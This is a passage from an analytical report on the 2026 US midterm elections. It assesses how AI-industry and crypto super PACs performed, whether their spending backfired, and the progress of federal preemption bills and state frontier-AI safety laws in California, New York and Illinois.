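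Public First's results split by party. The Democrats it backed won, including Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado, and Scott Wiener in California. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat. The network called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." But a network that picked candidates from both parties at random would have had a similar record in 2026. In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's candidate, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, won.

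All 11 general election targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two newer groups that attack the industry's allies, lost, although that count includes Jon Husted, the Republican in Ohio's Senate race, twice. Gage warns that most of these targets were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat can't be explained by his party's good year.

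### Why a 92 percent win rate means little

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

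White's numbers come to 84 wins in 92 races, or 91 percent, close to Fairshake's own figure. In the 18 competitive races, the only ones where money could plausibly change the result, Fairshake won 10, or 56 percent. Its overall win rate would have been 80 percent even if it had lost all 18. Choosing sides in those races by coin toss would have produced an expected overall rate of about 90 percent, just one win fewer than Fairshake's actual record.

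Backing sure winners rewards allies and may buy some goodwill. It also costs little. White found that safe bets made up 61 percent of the races in which crypto and AI super PACs spent money, but only 18 percent of the dollars. Fairshake's record was much worse when measured by money, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing campaigns.

Even 56 percent does not measure influence, because a super PAC can do well in competitive races by picking candidates with a slight edge, or do badly because the national mood turns against its side. Crypto super PACs did better in primaries, where a swing between the parties matters less. They spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake lost three races out of four.

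The industry's worst result of the three was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again and beat Husted. Crypto groups spent $64 million to support Husted and oppose Brown, more than the industry had ever spent on one race. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives a figure of $40 million for Ohio, apparently counting only the support for Husted.

Fairshake said Brown lost in 2024 "thanks to our efforts". Two years later the industry spent about 60 percent more against him in the same state, and he won. The money may have lost Brown votes both times, but the change in the political climate evidently had a larger effect, which makes it more likely that the climate also decided the 2024 race. This matters for AI because Leading the Future's power to frighten politicians came largely from Brown's defeat, and members of Congress can now point to his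 win despite the industry's spending.

### Did it backfire?

People who say the AI spending backfired can mean that it lost the industry's candidates votes, that it drew attention to AI, or that it put off the donors. The evidence is weakest for lost votes, though *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) does report that Andrews campaigned against Graham's ties to data centers and mentioned them in a victory speech. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against tech or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Their campaigns evidently thought the subject would win votes.

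But Democrats also won Senate races in Texas and Kansas, where AI groups spent little or nothing. If the industry's money had been what hurt Republicans, those backed by Public First should have done better, but most of them lost too. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the national climate was over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested, so a Republican could have done much worse than the polls predicted without losing votes over AI. To find out whether the spending backfired, someone would have to compare similar candidates who did and did not receive AI money, and even that comparison would be rough because there were so few competitive races.

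Hashim judged in Transformer that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. This is hard to reconcile with an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. But people can call an issue a major factor even when it only confirmed a choice they had already made. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest that AI mattered through other issues that did change votes, such as the economy and anger at a government that seems to serve the wealthy.

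There is better evidence that the spending drew attention to AI, at least in New York. Bores told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores has an interest in saying so, but the race did bring national coverage to a state legislator and a state bill. Elsewhere the effect was probably small, since the ads seldom mentioned AI. Even without super PACs, AI would almost certainly have become a bigger issue in 2026, because people had other reasons to think about it.

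The easiest change to see is that donors pulled back. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a second gift to Leading the Future. The large gifts Gage lists in November total no more than those donors had given by the end of March. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman had reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign, but his remark still undercut a network that Brockman had helped to fund.

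It is harder to tell why the network avoided close races in the general election. Claypool told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers and AI that threatened jobs. That may be the reason, but the network had reason to avoid those races anyway. Taking sides in the fight for Congress makes enemies for a group that wants allies in both parties, and safe incumbents will still be in office to vote on AI bills.

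Leading the Future says it is "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It finished the 2026 elections with just over $20 million left, about a third of what Fairshake had after 2024.

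## Has the spending stopped state AI laws or won federal preemption?

The AI industry most wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. By early December 2026, Congress had rejected or dropped two attempts at it and had not passed a third. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois had passed safety laws for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The industry's money may have weakened some bills and made some candidates quieter, but crypto got much more than that in the first year after its big election.

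### What crypto got after 2024

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act in July 2025, less than nine months after the 2024 elections. It set the first federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The Senate passed it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, and the House passed it 308 to 122.

Regulators changed course even faster. Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued several crypto companies, including Coinbase. Under Trump, the SEC dropped the Coinbase case, and its new chair, Paul Atkins, used to advise the industry, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

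Crypto's larger goal was the CLARITY Act, a bill of more than 600 pages that would put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a far smaller agency than the SEC, in charge of most crypto oversight. The House passed a version in July 2025, but the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking it up in September 2026. NPR attributed the defeat to entrenched Democratic opposition, as critics thought the rules were too lenient. The bill was still pending on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to start again in a Senate with many more Democrats.

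Trump is responsible for most of the change at the regulators. The president chooses the SEC's chair, and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race. Crypto executives separately gave Trump money, which may have helped, but that was ordinary donor politics, not the Fairshake playbook.

The GENIUS Act is better evidence for the playbook. Trump's support can explain the Republican votes, but it gave Democrats a reason to vote no. The 18 Democrats who voted yes included Ruben Gallego, Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff, all of whom Fairshake's ads had helped in 2024. Fairshake had picked Gallego and Slotkin because they were already friendly to crypto, so some of these senators would have voted yes anyway. Still, the spending probably made the most difference here.

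The CLARITY vote shows the limits of the method. It took place seven weeks before an election, Fairshake was spending even more than in 2024, and Trump backed the bill. By then, his support may have hurt the bill more than it helped among Democrats, many of whom had objected since 2025 to the Trump family's crypto businesses.

### Why preemption is harder to win

Crypto companies mainly wanted Congress to write federal rules for an industry that had few. AI companies want Congress to override rules that states are already passing, and most voters want more regulation of AI.

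The threat of attack ads is also better suited to stopping bills than to passing them. A legislator who is afraid of a super PAC can stay quiet about AI, and if enough legislators do that, a safety bill dies. But preemption needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, and frightened members would rather not go on record about AI at all. While Congress does nothing, the industry has to worry about more than 7,000 state legislators, too many to threaten one at a time.

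The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). The states reply that preemption would remove existing protections. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that some state lawmakers warned a federal framework could gut consumer protection and data privacy laws in Massachusetts. In June 2026, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from a draft bill, saying it would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly.

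The complaint that companies face 50 different state rulebooks is weaker for frontier AI, the most advanced models, than for AI in general. The state frontier laws apply to a few large companies that can afford lawyers, and New York rewrote its law to be closer to California's. State rules on how businesses use AI, for example in hiring or health care, affect many more companies and vary more, so a small company that sells software in every state has a better case for national rules than OpenAI does.

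### The attempts in Congress

The first serious attempt at federal preemption came in spring 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. It would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", in the words of the legal research group LawAI. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Leading the Future launched the following month, so the vote isn't evidence of whether its spending works, but it does show how much support the network still had to win.

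Late in 2025, Trump pressed Republicans to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but they dropped the preemption measure in December. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it "controversial" and said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Republicans controlled both chambers, so Democratic opposition alone can't explain the failure.

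Later that month, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding might make a state hesitate. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

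In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, it would have created federal requirements for frontier models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The law firm DLA Piper thought the draft could override all three state frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). LawAI called it a compromise in the truest sense, "which means that everyone hates it", and thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

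In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and outside safety checks. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that Public First's Brad Carson has also led, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

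Each successive version offered the industry less. In 2025, it might have won ten years without state AI laws, with no new federal duties. A year later, the leading proposal offered narrower preemption in exchange for federal safety rules. Leading the Future can call this the national framework it always wanted, but it is much stricter than the light regulation its donors sought.

Even this bill did not pass before the elections. In late September, News From The States (2026) judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before November was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. That month, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but not necessarily to do so quickly.

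### The states kept passing laws

Of the four states Leading the Future chose to start in, all but Ohio have since enacted frontier safety laws.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a month after the network's launch, and the law has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

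Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The RAISE Act is the industry's best claim to some influence. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes that would bring it closer to California's law, which Transformer covered under the headline "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". She signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

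TechCrunch reported at the time that Hochul had proposed the changes after lobbying by the tech industry. This is evidence that lobbying influenced the changes, but lobbying is much older than the Fairshake playbook. Leading the Future had just announced its campaign against Alex Bores, and Hochul was facing reelection in 2026, so the threat of spending might have added to the pressure. Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, because matching laws are easier to defend against the complaint that state laws create a patchwork. The campaign against Bores did not stop New York from passing a law.

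Meta aimed its super PAC money at the states, where a few hundred thousand dollars is a large sum in a legislative race. In Illinois, only one of the four state-level candidates backed by Making Our Tomorrow, a Meta-funded group, won in the March primaries, according to the Financial Times article *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*. Four primaries are too few to judge the whole effort. But the legislature passed SB 315 a few months later, so if Meta's spending was meant to scare Illinois legislators off regulating AI, it didn't work.

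### Are lawmakers keeping quiet?

Bills that legislators never introduce because they fear a super PAC are harder to count than laws that pass, so the evidence for deterrence comes mostly from what people in politics say about it.

The most detailed account, the Financial Times report from April 2026, said top party consultants had advised Democratic candidates not to antagonize the pro-AI groups, even though the party's own polls showed broad support for tougher rules. People close to four campaigns confirmed this anonymously. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser who works at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, described a "chilling effect" and said there was little upside in risking $20 million of hostile spending. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona agreed that the money was having an effect. Besides Bores, the Financial Times found only a handful of Democrats who had put AI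 at the center of their campaigns, including Scott Wiener in California and two Senate candidates in Michigan.

The advice had not changed much by September. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report that strategists in three top House races were telling candidates to avoid talking about AI regulation for fear of a "tidal wave" of spending.

These reports describe seven campaigns at most, and candidates don't always follow advice. Some would have said little about AI anyway, since few voters ranked it among their main concerns. Alyssa Cass, a consultant to Bores, described "a culture of fear that is divorced from the reality on the ground".

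Democrats ran ads against the tech industry in more than 130 races, which is hard to reconcile with a general silence. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on these ads, and found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big tech companies and wants Democrats to keep running such ads, but it is right that campaigns usually test a message before paying to air it.

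Both accounts can be true, though. Most of these ads linked tech companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Candidates could run them without promising to regulate AI models, the promise that worried the consultants. The industry may have kept candidates away from regulating models, the policy it cared about most, without keeping them from attacking the industry itself.

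The fear may also have been exaggerated. The Financial Times put the pro-AI groups' funds at more than $300 million, some of it for state races. By Gage's count, the industry side spent less than a tenth as much on federal races, and candidates now know it spent so little.

Donors can also influence legislation by supporting politicians who already agree with them. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that members of the House Democrats' commission on AI received outsized support from the industry. In April, Leading the Future backed five House Democrats, including one of the commission's co-chairs. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had appointed the co-chairs the year before, so the endorsement didn't win that member the post. The network was probably rewarding people who already agreed with it, which still gives them a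 reason not to change their minds.

The industry has had more success with the president, mostly through means other than super PAC spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes how AI companies and executives gave heavily to Trump's inauguration before turning to Congress. The center, which wants to limit big money in politics, believes the donors clearly got something in return. Trump had his own reasons to favor the industry, but the order to challenge state laws came from the White House, where super PACs that spend on congressional races have the least influence.

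### What changes in January

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Axios predicted in June that if they won the House, their own AI framework would probably replace the Obernolte–Trahan deal as the main federal bill. The commission's members would then have much influence over that framework, which makes the industry's support for some of them more valuable than its record in close races suggests.

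Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027. It would require testing and government approval for the most powerful models and preempt state law more narrowly. He thinks members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after the election. He estimates that Democrats will hold up to 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require.

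A veto would be much harder to overcome. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives with full attendance. Even with 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim suggests that Trump might sign such a bill, because the defeat may discredit the advisers who steered him toward the industry, and AI companies are likely to soften their opposition. That is possible, but Trump has spent two years trying to get rid of state AI laws.

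The veto protects the industry from strict federal rules, but preemption requires Democratic votes, and Democrats have little reason to give up state laws without strong national standards in return. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws stay. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expect the patchwork of state rules to continue, though they think the election could bring a federal standard. They note that tech stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote and connect the loss to the coming change in Congress.

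The most likely deal would combine national safety rules with limits on what states can add. The industry would get a single set of rules for frontier models, and Leading the Future could fairly call that part of its program a success. But the rules would probably be stricter than any the states had passed when the network was founded.
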